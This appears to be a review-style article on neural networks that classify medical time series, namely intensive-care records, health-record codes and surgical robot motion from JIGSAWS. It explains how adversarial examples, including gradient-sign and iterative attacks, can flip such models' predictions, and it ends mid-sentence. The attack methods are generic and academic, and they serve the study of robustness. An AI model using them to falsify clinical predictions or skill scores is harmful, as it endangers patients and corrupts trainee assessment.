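# Neural networks for surgical motion data and health records, and how small input changes can mislead them

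## Medical time series, neural networks and adversarial examples

A medical time series is a sequence of measurements or events ordered by time, from one patient or one surgical trial. Examples include a patient's heart rate during a night in intensive care and the path of a robotic needle driver during a practice suture. Researchers train neural networks to attach a label to such a series. In *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz (2020) gives the example of a model built from electrocardiograms of healthy people and heart patients, which predicts whether a new recording shows disease. In robotic surgery, the label is the operator's skill level, and for electronic health records it is an outcome such as death or heart failure.

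These networks have a weakness that first drew wide attention in image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change a network's answer by altering a picture in a way chosen to mislead it, even when a person could hardly see the difference. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to intensive-care records for a clinical purpose. If a small change to one laboratory value turns a prediction of survival into a prediction of death, staff have a reason to measure that value carefully.

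### Three forms of data

Surgical motion data forms a dense grid of numbers. JIGSAWS, the public dataset used in most work on surgical skill, contains recordings of eight people suturing, passing needles and tying knots with a da Vinci surgical robot. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate and interpretable evaluation of surgical skills from kinematic data*, describe its 76 motion variables, which the robot records 30 times a second. The variables cover four manipulators (two hand controls and the two instrument arms that follow them), with 19 per manipulator: three each for position, linear velocity and rotational velocity, nine for the rotation matrix that describes orientation, and one for the gripper. A suturing trial lasts about a minute and a half, according to *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention*, so one trial produces roughly 2,700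 rows and about 205,000 numbers.

Those numbers depend on each other. A hand cannot travel far in a thirtieth of a second, so neighbouring rows are nearly alike. Velocity follows from position, and the nine entries of a rotation matrix encode only three angles. Arbitrary edits to the values soon produce data that no robot arm could generate. But *Blob representation of robotic surgical scenes for position-aware video generation* notes that the signals carry noise from the robot itself. A small enough alteration could go unnoticed in that noise.

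Vital signs and laboratory values form a coarser grid of hours by variables. Sun and colleagues took theirs from MIMIC-III, a public set of de-identified intensive-care records from a Boston hospital covering 2001 to 2012. Each patient has a grid of 912 cells, with 48 hourly rows and 19 columns, six for vital signs and thirteen for laboratory values. Blood isn't drawn every hour, so software fills the gaps. Sun and colleagues insert the patient's own average. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, repeat the last known value, or use a preset normal value if there is none, and give the network an extra marker for whether the measurement was taken in that hour. Sun and colleagues then rescale every variable so that its lowest value in the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. On that scale a change of 0.02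 is 2% of the range, which would be two beats per minute if heart rates in the data ran from 40 to 140.

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) used health records covering 14 million visits by 263,000 patients over eight years. Each record is a list of visits, and each visit contains a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs or procedures. The visits are in order, with irregular gaps between them, but the codes within a visit have no order. A common encoding represents each visit as a long vector with a position for every code in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the code is present and 0 if it is absent. The smallest possible change to such a record therefore adds or removes a whole code, such as a diagnosis of diabetes, rather than shifting a value by a small amount like 0.02.

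### How a network turns data into a score

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the known labels. Types of network differ in how they account for time.

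A convolutional network slides short filters, which are small sets of weights, along the time axis. At each time step, a filter computes a weighted sum of the few samples it covers, so a given wobble of the instrument produces the same response wherever it occurs in the trial. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues use three layers of filters, with each filter three samples long. Each value in the last layer therefore depends on seven consecutive samples, less than a quarter of a second of motion. The network averages the response of each of its 32 final filters over the whole trial, a step called global average pooling, which also lets it handle trials of different lengths. It then computes one weighted sum of these averages for each skill level.

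An LSTM (long short-term memory network) goes through the grid one row at a time and carries a memory vector c from each hour to the next. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the update, here slightly condensed:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

The vector g(t) holds candidate new content, computed from the current hour's values and the network's own previous output. The network computes the gates f(t) and i(t) from the same two inputs, and their values lie between 0 and 1. It keeps the old memory where f(t) is near 1 and erases it where f(t) is near 0, while i(t) controls how much of the new content enters. Another gate controls how much of the memory appears in the hour's output. In Sun and colleagues' network, one ordinary layer converts the output after hour 48 into two numbers, one for survival and one for death.

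Attention uses a weighted average instead of a running memory. The network turns each visit into a vector, computes a relevance score for each, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the vectors with those weights. Choi and colleagues use two levels of weights, one over visits and one over the variables within a visit, and process the visits in reverse order so that recent ones are likely to get more weight. A transformer stacks many attention layers, each of which computes a weighted average for every element of the record over the other elements. It also needs the time or position of each element as input. *Transfer Learning for Clinical Time Series Analysis using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared LSTMs with a model built on attention alone, using the first 48 hours of MIMIC-III stays. Newer work such as *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) trains a single large foundation model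 on health records for several tasks.

In all of these networks, the last layer outputs one unbounded number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference z between the logits and equals 1 / (1 + e^−z). A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88. For a model with a single output, "the logit" means this z. The decision threshold is the probability above which the hospital treats the output as an alarm. It need not be 0.5, and a ward that worries most about missed cases may set it lower.

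The input gradient gives, for every cell of the input, how fast the score changes when that cell alone changes a little. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients for training, also computes this one. An attacker uses it to change the data while keeping the weights fixed, the reverse of what training does. The fast gradient sign method, for example, shifts every cell by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

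### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

Let x be the original input, f the model and t the wrong label that the attacker wants. Szegedy and colleagues look for the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = t, with every cell of x + r inside its permitted range.

The exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a sum of two terms, the size of r and the model's loss on the wrong label, and adjusted the balance between them until the label changed. Much of the later work instead sets a limit ε and searches all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε for the one that most degrades the model's prediction. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen label, from untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong one. The two are the same for a model that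 only predicts death or survival, but they differ for a three-level skill rating, where an attacker may want "expert" and not "intermediate".

The definition of an adversarial example assumes that the small change leaves the correct answer as it was. This assumption is much safer for photographs than for patients. A picture of a bus still shows a bus after its pixels change slightly. Sun and colleagues warn that adding both hypertension and heart failure to a record in effect creates a new heart condition, and a model that then predicts a higher risk has made no mistake. The numerical size of a change is only a proxy for whether it is clinically harmless. Carlini and Wagner concede that even for images, no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

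Four measures of size recur in the literature. The table applies them to two alterations of a 912-cell record.

| Measure | Definition | All 912 cells moved by 0.02 | One cell moved by 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed cells | 912 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 18.24 | 0.60 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.02 | 0.60 |

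The two alterations are the same size under L2, but one is a faint shift across two days of data and the other is a single extreme laboratory value. L-infinity suits instrument motion, where sensor noise affects every sample anyway. L0 suits diagnosis codes and cases where a person retypes a few entries. Because L0 takes only whole-number values, it has no useful gradient for optimisation, so Sun and colleagues penalise L1 instead, which tends to leave most cells exactly unchanged.

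### A worked example with 912 cells

Small changes can have a large effect because there are so many cells to change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this with the simplest model there is, a linear score, which multiplies each cell by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every cell by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, no change works against another, and the score rises by

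ε × (average absolute weight) × (number of cells).

A linear risk score over the 48 hours and 19 variables has 912 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.05, shifting every input by 0.02 in its worst direction adds 0.02 × 0.05 × 912 = 0.912 to the logit. For a patient with a logit of −0.5, this raises the logit to 0.41 and the probability of death from 0.38 to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the patient moves from low risk to high risk, although no value has changed by more than 2% of its range. A shift of about 0.011 per input is enough to bring the logit to zero. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a small perturbation is enough whenever the score is small compared with the overall size of the weights. Predictions are therefore easier to change for patients near the threshold.

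If each cell instead changes by 0.02 up or down at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels. If all the weights have an absolute size of 0.05, the typical net change in the logit is 0.02 × 0.05 × √912, or about 0.03, which leaves the probability between 0.37 and 0.38. Unequal weights make the figure somewhat larger. The net change would have to be more than sixteen times the typical one to move this patient over the threshold. The gap between the deliberate and random effects also widens with the size of the input, because the deliberate effect grows with the number of cells and the random effect only with its square root. It would therefore be wider for a surgical trial, which has more than two hundred times as many cells as this record.

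Experiments on handwritten digits support the arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction for the classifier, the error rate rose to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues found that deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made their classifier get every digit wrong. It still got about half the digits right under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made them hardly readable.

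Researchers disagree about how far a linear sum explains the behaviour of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that these networks, including LSTMs, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by following image networks along the line from an input to its adversarial version. It found significant non-linear behaviour even within a small distance, and more of it in the attack direction than in random directions. Wiedeman and Wang, in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (2024), prefer the explanation that networks rely on statistical patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person and are easy to disturb. The 912-cell sum, which is exact for logistic regression, is therefore only a guide for an LSTM. The contrast between chosen and random changes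 holds under either explanation, since Szegedy and colleagues also saw it in non-linear networks.

### What an attacker can see and change

The attacks so far assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's weights. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes white-box access as full knowledge of the system and says the main reason to study it is to test a model against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the system, such as the architecture but not the weights.

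Black-box attackers can't see a model's gradient, but they can estimate it by changing one cell at a time and watching the output probability. For the 912-cell record, each estimate takes 913 queries, which is easy for a program with unrestricted access but would stand out in a hospital system that logs its use. Attackers can also train a substitute model, create an adversarial example for it, and send that example to the real model. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, and Wiedeman and Wang regard transfer as the property that makes black-box attacks viable. But transfer is far from certain. When Szegedy and colleagues tested examples made for one digit classifier on another, the second model's error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Researchers use substitutes too. *ROAST* (2026) notes that prediction models in healthcare are often confidential, and so tests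 its methods on published time-series models instead.

Attacks also differ in timing, which is separate from the attacker's access. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model already in use, which affects the prediction for that patient but not the model itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, which changes the model's weights and can affect predictions for any later patient. A backdoor attack requires both steps, with a pattern planted in the training data and the same pattern added to a later input. For clinical models, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) lists these attacks alongside privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data and need not change any prediction.

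### Measuring predictions when the outcome is rare

Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags. Precision is the share of flags that are true cases. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case; random guessing gives 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision over all levels of recall.

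Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is misleading when few patients have the outcome. In the mortality data of Harutyunyan and colleagues, 13.23% of stays end in death, so a rule that predicts survival for everyone is 87% accurate. In their deterioration data, where the label is death within the next 24 hours, 2.06% of labels are positive, so the same rule is 98% accurate.

The LSTM of Sun and colleagues shows how accuracy can mislead. It has an AUC of 0.909, a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.41, in data where 11.1% of patients die. Out of 1,000 such patients, it would flag about 219, of whom 90 die, and would miss 21 deaths. Its accuracy would be about 85%, below the 89% of a rule that never flags anyone, even though that rule is useless and the model identifies about four in five of the patients who die. AUC can also mislead, because it does not reflect how many false alarms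 accumulate when non-cases vastly outnumber cases. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, where random scoring gives only the outcome's base rate, about 0.13 for mortality and 0.02 for deterioration.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the model's output changes as the attacker intended. Interpreting it requires knowing which cases were attacked. Sun and colleagues attacked only the records of patients their model had classified correctly, so their success rates exclude patients it had misclassified.

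## How networks rate surgical skill from instrument motion

A senior surgeon usually rates a trainee's skill by watching them operate and filling in a form. This takes a lot of expert time, and raters don't always agree. Surgical robots can record every movement of their instruments, so researchers have tried to compute the rating from these recordings. Most have used the JIGSAWS dataset, which includes only eight operators, and this limits how far their results generalize.

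### Tasks, trials and labels in JIGSAWS

The eight operators, all right-handed, attempted three bench exercises five times each on a da Vinci robot at Johns Hopkins University. *Exploring the Limitations and Implications of the JIGSAWS Dataset for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Hendricks, Panoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercises. In suturing, the operator drives a needle through fabric four times, in and out at dots on either side of a marked incision. In knot tying, the operator ties sutures around a flexible tube, and in needle passing, the operator passes the needle through a series of small metal hoops. The operators could not move the camera, which surgeons often adjust in real operations.

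The robot recorded the same 76 variables from its four manipulators in every trial. *Motion analysis of the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set* (Lefor, Harada and colleagues, 2020) reports 39 usable trials of suturing, 36 of knot tying and 28 of needle passing. Data corruption made the other 17 of the 120 trials unusable.

Every trial has an experience label, which is fixed for each operator, and a rating, which can change from one trial to the next. The label depends on how many hours of robotic surgery the operator reported. The four novices reported fewer than 10 hours, the two intermediates 10 to 100, and the two experts more than 100. For the rating, one surgeon watched the videos without knowing who was operating and gave one to five points for each of six aspects (respect for tissue, suture and needle handling, time and motion, flow of operation, overall performance,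 and quality of the final product), so the total lies between 6 and 30.

### A network that follows the layout of the robot

In *Evaluating surgical skills from kinematic data using convolutional neural networks*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018) were among the first to train a network directly on these recordings. Earlier methods needed hand-designed summaries of the motion, or a person to mark where each surgical gesture began and ended. The main difficulty was that a surgical trial has 76 channels measuring quite different things, while a colour picture has only three. The group therefore designed the network to combine closely related variables first and the rest later.

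The first layer processes each kind of variable separately for each manipulator. Position, linear velocity, rotational velocity, orientation and gripper each have their own filters. One filter might respond to a sudden change in an instrument's direction, for example, but it can't use data from the gripper. The second layer merges the five kinds of variable for each manipulator, so a filter there could respond to an instrument that turns while its gripper closes. Only the third layer combines all four manipulators and can reflect how the two hands work together. The number of filters doubles with each layer, from 8 to 16 to 32.

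Global average pooling then averages each of the 32 responses over time, and the network computes one logit per experience level from these means. The averaging discards the order of events and the length of the trial, so the output can depend on how fast the instruments moved but not directly on how long the operator took. Trial length is informative in knot tying, where Lefor and colleagues found that longer trials tended to get lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.69.

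The group trained a separate network for each exercise, with default settings, and averaged the results of 40 runs because the random starting weights affect the outcome. The networks assigned the right experience level in 100% of suturing and needle-passing trials and 92.1% of knot-tying trials. In these tests, the training data included other trials by the same operators.

The 2019 version of the work, *Accurate and interpretable evaluation of surgical skills from kinematic data*, also predicts the ratings. It keeps the three layers of filters but replaces the three outputs with six, one for each aspect that the surgeon scored, and drops the softmax. Training minimises the mean squared difference between predicted and actual scores. The group measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the trials in the same order as the ratings and about 0 if the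 two orders are unrelated. The average correlation over the six aspects was 0.60 for suturing, 0.57 for needle passing and 0.65 for knot tying. Zia and Essa (2017), in *Automated Surgical Skill Assessment in RMIS Training*, had already reached 0.59, 0.45 and 0.66 with hand-designed features, so the network was clearly better only in needle passing.

### Class activation maps

A trainee gets little help from the bare word "novice". The network can also show which moments contributed most to its output, because everything after the third layer is averaging and addition. Let A_k(t) be the response of filter k at time t, and let w_k be that filter's weight for the level "novice". The class activation map is

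M(t) = w_1 × A_1(t) + w_2 × A_2(t) + … + w_32 × A_32(t).

The mean of the map M(t) over the trial equals the logit for "novice", apart from a constant. Suppose only two filters matter, with weights of 2 and −1. When they respond with 3 and 1, M(t) is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and that moment pushes the output towards "novice". When they respond with 0 and 2, M(t) is −2, and that moment pushes the output away from "novice".

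The researchers drew the path of the operator's hand in three dimensions and coloured it by the value of the map. For one novice, the red stretches occurred where the operator pulled the suture through. The same method works for each of the six predicted scores. In one knot-tying trial, the predicted score for needle handling depended on a few short stretches of the path, while the predicted score for the quality of the final product depended on many more.

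The map breaks down the logit exactly, which few explanation methods for neural networks do. But each map covers only one skill level, while the decision depends on the differences between levels. A moment that raises the "novice" logit may raise the "expert" logit just as much, and only subtracting one map from the other would show this. The map also marks a time without identifying the fault or the variables involved. The group had not checked with expert surgeons whether the marked moments were the ones that mattered, and they list this as future work.

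Hutchinson, Chen and Alemzadeh (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Motion-level Skill Assessment in Robotic Surgery*, used a method whose results are easier for a trainee to understand. They searched the JIGSAWS trials for movements that the operator immediately undid, such as touching the needle to the fabric and lifting it off again. Suturing and knot-tying trials with more of these reversals had lower ratings. Many of the reversals came from misjudged depth or a badly held needle, and a training system could play back the video clips of them.

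### Rating two seconds at a time

Wang and Fey (2018), in *Deep Learning with Convolutional Neural Network for Objective Skill Evaluation*, wanted a system that could give feedback during the exercise. They cut each recording into two-second windows of 60 samples, starting a new window every second, and gave each window the label of its whole trial. They also treated the hand controls and the instrument arms as separate examples with 38 variables each. These steps turned a few dozen trials per exercise into between 3,542 and 6,780 examples.

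The network has three convolutional stages. In each stage, filters two samples long slide along the window, and max pooling then keeps the larger of each pair of neighbouring responses, which halves the length. The number of filters rises from 38 to 76 to 152. Two fully connected layers combine the remaining values, and softmax gives the probabilities of the three skill levels. This design keeps some of the order of events within a window, which average pooling would discard, but it only accepts windows of one fixed length.

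Wang and Fey's main accuracies are 92.5% for suturing, 95.4% for needle passing and 91.3% for knot tying. These are for skill levels they derived from the ratings, with cut-offs at 19 and 24 points for suturing and at 15 and 20 for the other two exercises. With the experience labels that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used, the accuracies were 93.4%, 89.8% and 84.9%. Even these aren't directly comparable with the other network's 100%, because they were measured on two-second windows and a whole trial contains far more information. Three-second windows raised the accuracy by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points.

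Intermediates were the hardest to classify. In knot tying, the network labelled 34% of their windows as novice. *Deep Neural Networks for the Assessment of Surgical Skills* (2021), a systematic review of 25 papers, found the same weakness across studies that used JIGSAWS, including a video network that misclassified every intermediate in knot tying.

### Holding out a trial or holding out a surgeon

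Both groups tested their networks on held-out trials. In the standard version of this test, researchers train on four of each operator's five trials, test on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on every trial. The network always trains on other trials by the person it has to classify. Each operator has a single experience label, so a network that only recognised the eight operators by their habits of movement would score 100%, even if the labels "novice" and "expert" were assigned at random.

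The alternative is to hold out all of one surgeon's trials, train on the other seven people, and repeat for each surgeon. This is much closer to the intended use, which is rating a trainee the system has no earlier data on. Zia and Essa ran both tests with the same motion data and a simple classifier that gives each trial the label of the most similar training trial. The table gives their accuracies for four ways of summarising the motion, with held-out-trial accuracy first and held-out-surgeon accuracy second.

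| Summary of the motion | Suturing | Knot tying | Needle passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate entropy (how predictable the motion is) | 100% / 88.2% | 99.9% / 77.4% | 100% / 85.7% |
| Discrete cosine transform (slow components of the motion) | 100% / 64.7% | 99.7% / 54.8% | 99.9% / 35.7% |
| Discrete Fourier transform (also slow components) | 100% / 64.7% | 99.9% / 51.6% | 99.9% / 46.4% |
| Sequential motion texture | 99.7% / 35.3% | 99.6% / 32.3% | 99.9% / 57.1% |

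All four methods score almost perfectly on held-out trials, so that test doesn't separate them. Their accuracy ranges from useful to worthless when they are tested on held-out surgeons. The texture method is right only 35.3% of the time, whereas always answering "novice" would be right about 49% of the time, because novices performed 19 of the 39 usable suturing trials. Approximate entropy is the most accurate on new surgeons. Zia and Essa's explanation is that experts move more smoothly and predictably, which would be a property of skill that carries over from one person to another.

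These papers report no held-out-surgeon results for either network. *Accurate and interpretable evaluation of surgical skills from kinematic data* lists this as a limitation and attributes it to the dataset, because holding out one expert leaves only one to learn from. *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks* (2019) also says that JIGSAWS is too small for this test to give meaningful results for methods that learn from data. The objection is fair, and it applies to good results too. A method that got seven surgeons entirely right and one entirely wrong would score about 87% on suturing, so even the 88.2% for approximate entropy could depend on one surgeon. But the shortage of experts doesn't make the easier test any more informative about new trainees. The 100% from 2018 is best read as an early demonstration that a network can detect stable differences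 between eight people from their movements.

### Experience and performance

The labels are also a problem. If hours of practice made the operators better at these exercises, the experts should have the highest ratings. Lefor and colleagues compared the two kinds of label in 2020, and Hendricks and colleagues later calculated the same averages.

| | Suturing | Knot tying | Needle passing |
|---|---|---|---|
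| Mean rating, novices | 17.5 | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Mean rating, intermediates | 25.1 | 17.1 | 14.0 |
| Mean rating, experts | 16.3 | 17.7 | 12.4 |
| Rank correlation of experience with rating | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.29 |

Average scores rise with experience only in knot tying, and even there the experts barely outscore the intermediates. In suturing, the experts have the lowest average of the three groups. In needle passing, scores fall as experience rises, although that correlation is not statistically significant. Hendricks and colleagues conclude that experience and performance are only loosely related in JIGSAWS. They suggest that experienced surgeons may have missed being able to move the camera, that the bench exercises may not resemble surgery closely enough, or that the only rater may have been unused to judging such exercises. They doubt that the ratings are arbitrary, because the acceleration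 of the instrument arms correlated with the scores for handling, motion and quality in all three exercises.

Data from eight operators cannot support their further suggestion that robotic training programmes may need revision. The significance tests treat each trial as a separate observation, yet the ten expert suturing trials come from two people, and the ten intermediate trials from another two. These two experts did receive lower suturing ratings than the two intermediates, which is enough to undermine the experience label as a measure of skill within JIGSAWS. It does not show that experts in general would do worse.

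For a model trained on the experience labels, "expert" means that the recording resembles those of two people with more than 100 hours on the robot. In suturing, the experts had the lowest average rating of any group, but a perfect model would still give them its highest grade. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute their network's lower accuracy in knot tying to the small gap in ratings between experts and intermediates. But novices and experts also have similar ratings in suturing, and the network separates them without error, so it must be using differences in movement that the rater did not reward.

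Wang and Fey's results support the same conclusion. Under their cut-offs, the average expert rating falls in the novice band for suturing and needle passing and in the intermediate band for knot tying, while the average intermediate rating in suturing counts as expert. Yet their network learned both sets of labels about equally well in suturing, with accuracies of 93.4% and 92.5%. High accuracy shows that a network can predict a label from the motion, but not whether the label is a good measure of skill. This also matters for attacks on signal classifiers, because the "correct" answer that an attack changes may itself be a poor description of how well someone operated.

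Ratings are the better target, but they should come from more than one rater. In *Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Assessing Surgeon Technical Skill*, Kasa, Burns and colleagues (2022) collected a larger dataset of knots tied by hand, without a robot. It has 360 trials by 72 trainees and surgeons, with ratings from three senior residents who did not know whose work they were judging. A sensor tracked the joints of both hands, and a photograph recorded the finished knot. The models were tested only on people who were not in the training set. On most aspects of skill, they agreed with the average rating about as well as the individual raters did. The test set was small, with 35 trials by seven people.

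### Motion against video

By 2026 much of the research had moved from instrument motion to video. In *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery* (January 2026), Hu, Ranne and colleagues compared seven networks on the JIGSAWS suturing trials. Two used only motion, three only video and two both. All seven predicted the six rating scores from windows of 50 samples, a little under two seconds. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, averaged over the six aspects.

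| Model | Input | Held-out trials | Held-out surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | motion | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | motion | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Convolutional network | video | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | video | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | video | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Two LSTMs | both | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Two transformers | both | 0.81 | 0.65 |

These averages don't support the abstract's recommendation of combined models. A video-only model had the best result in each test, and adding motion data to the video LSTM lowered its held-out-surgeon score from 0.84 to 0.67. The argument for combining video and motion rests mainly on plots of two example trials, in which the combined model's predictions were steadier over time.

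The choice of test again changes the ranking. The plain convolutional network ranks first with held-out trials but next to last with held-out surgeons, behind even the motion-only LSTM. The LSTM did only slightly worse with held-out surgeons than with held-out trials, possibly because its input consists of relative measures, such as the distance between the hands and the speed of each hand. Absolute positions might make a particular surgeon easier to recognise, though Hu and colleagues did not test this.

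Their time plots also suggest why motion data alone is not enough. When an operator pulled the needle out, the motion-based prediction often jumped up while the video-based one dropped. The pull was smooth, which looks skilful in the motion data, but the video showed the simulated tissue stretching. The rater had scored the trials from video on six aspects. One was respect for tissue, and instrument motion gives little direct information about it.

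### From the bench to the operating room

Bench results may not carry over to surgery. The most direct test of this with motion data looked at gesture recognition rather than skill rating. Itzkovich, Sharon and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization of Deep Learning Gesture Classification in Robotic-Assisted Surgical Data*, trained an LSTM on JIGSAWS to recognise surgical gestures. It did poorly on other bench data and on data that resembled real surgery. Training on artificially rotated copies of the recordings helped only with the bench data. Performance on the surgery-like data improved notably once the researchers added the instrument arms' joint angles to the input and included surgery-like data in the training. A skill-rating network that uses the same variables could well have the same problem, because its filters also depend on how the robot and the task are set up.

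The newest evidence on rating skill in real operations comes from video. *SurgFusion-Net* (He, Tesfai and colleagues, 2026) introduced two sets of recordings with expert ratings, one of 37 robotic hysterectomies by 11 surgeons and the other of 33 robotic prostate removals by eight surgeons. Existing video-only methods trained on these recordings reached rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.71, although several of them had scored above 0.8 on JIGSAWS. He and colleagues attribute the drop to longer videos and frequent camera movement. Their own model, which combines the video with the outlines of the instruments and with optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves, reached 0.83 and 0.85. For comparison, the two surgeons who rated the hysterectomies agreed with each other at 0.76.

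The 0.83 and 0.85 come from random splits of the data, which can put the same surgeon in both the training and the test set. He and colleagues held out surgeons on JIGSAWS, and the correlation fell only from 0.92 to 0.89. That is encouraging, but the same test on the operating-room data would be more informative, since those recordings come from more people and from operations on actual patients.

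### Use in surgical training

Hutchinson and colleagues note that surgical robots and simulators already score practice exercises automatically from system logs, video and motion data. The scores mainly cover efficiency, safety and measures specific to the task or procedure, and they are not detailed enough to pinpoint a trainee's errors. Typical motion measures are the time taken, the length of the instrument's path and the number of separate movements. These are easy to explain to a trainee, but they don't always distinguish skill levels. When Lefor and colleagues computed them for JIGSAWS, experts were faster than novices in suturing and knot tying, but none of the measures reliably separated the two groups in needle passing.

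According to Lefor and colleagues, researchers also need approval from the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, to obtain motion data from a da Vinci robot, and the company had authorised only a few institutions by 2020. This helps to explain why so many groups rely on data from the same eight operators. It also limits who could collect the larger datasets needed for a fair test on new surgeons.

How much an error matters depends on how a training programme uses the score. If the score is used as feedback during practice, a wrong rating wastes some of the trainee's time. Kasa and colleagues report that surgical education is gradually moving towards requiring objective assessment of competence for advancement. If the score is used for that purpose, a wrong rating could hold back a capable surgeon or pass an unready one. Surgical equipment companies also have an interest in the research. Intuitive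 Surgical helped fund the comparison by Hu and colleagues and employs one of its authors, and Medtronic's digital surgery division supported the work of He and colleagues.

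## How small changes mislead models of continuous signals, including surgical motion

If a training programme used automatic scores to decide who advances, someone might have a reason to alter a recording. It is unclear whether a small alteration would change the score. Searches under several wordings found no published adversarial attack on a model that rates surgical skill. The closest measurements come from other continuous signals, such as heart tracings and engine noise, and from surgical robots that researchers misled through the camera. Instrument motion is subject to physical constraints that most of those signals lack, which affects how far the results apply to it.

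### Gradient-sign attacks

The fast gradient sign method, which shifts every sample of a signal x up or down by the same amount ε, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J(x, y))

Here J is the model's loss, y is the current label, and ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. One step is enough for a linear score, but in a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a large step can reach a region where the original gradient no longer reliably gives the direction that increases the loss.

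The iterated form takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x(i+1) = clip( x(i) + α × sign(∇J(x(i), y)) )

If a sample moves more than ε from its original value, the clip operation moves it back to that limit. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02, a sample needs at least five steps to reach the limit, and it can reverse direction on the way if the gradient changes sign. This procedure is called the basic iterative method. Projected gradient descent is nearly the same, and Wiedeman and Wang call it the most common algorithm for attacks that limit the largest single change.

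### The test on 85 datasets

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, who built the convolutional skill network, also ran the first broad test of these attacks on time series. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), they trained a residual network on each of the 85 datasets in the UCR archive, a public collection that ranges from food spectra to engine noise. The network has nine convolutional layers, followed by the same averaging over time that the skill network uses. The researchers altered only the test data and set ε to 0.1, a value taken from work on images.

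The single-step attack lowered accuracy by 43.2% on average and the iterated attack by 56.89%. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative decreases, but its other figures fit percentage points. On beef spectra, the decreases are 56.7% and 66.7%, which correspond to 17 and 20 of the 30 test series. On spectra of dry-cured ham, the iterated attack cut accuracy from 80% to 21%. On coffee beans, the single-step attack cut it from 100% to 50%, no better than guessing between the two varieties.

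When the group raised ε, the limit on how much an attack can change the signal, on recordings of engine noise, the iterated attack brought accuracy close to zero, while the single-step attack began to fail. The single-step attack is much faster, though, and could run in real time.

Accuracy fell on every dataset except the smallest in the archive, where the network was right only 30% of the time before the attack. Three simulated datasets were among the six hardest to attack, perhaps because their designers built the classes around shapes that a person can easily tell apart. Short series were also harder to attack. The shortest, daily electricity demand with 24 readings, was the second hardest, and misleading the network on one example the group examined took an ε of at least 0.3. This agrees with the arithmetic for linear models, where the effect of a deliberate change grows with the number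 of cells. By the same reasoning, a whole suturing trial would be easy to attack because it has so many cells.

The altered series also misled a second network that the attack had not used, reducing its accuracy by 38.2% and 42.8%. This result is the most relevant of the set because that network is fully convolutional, like the one for surgical skill. But every series in the test has a single variable. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues cite their skill network as an example of time-series classification in health care but did not attack it.

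### Smoother and better-hidden changes

A person can often spot a gradient-sign attack on a heart tracing. All the samples move by multiples of one fixed step, so the perturbation jumps between levels and leaves square waves that no heart produces. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, removed them by building smoothness into the attack. They define the altered tracing as

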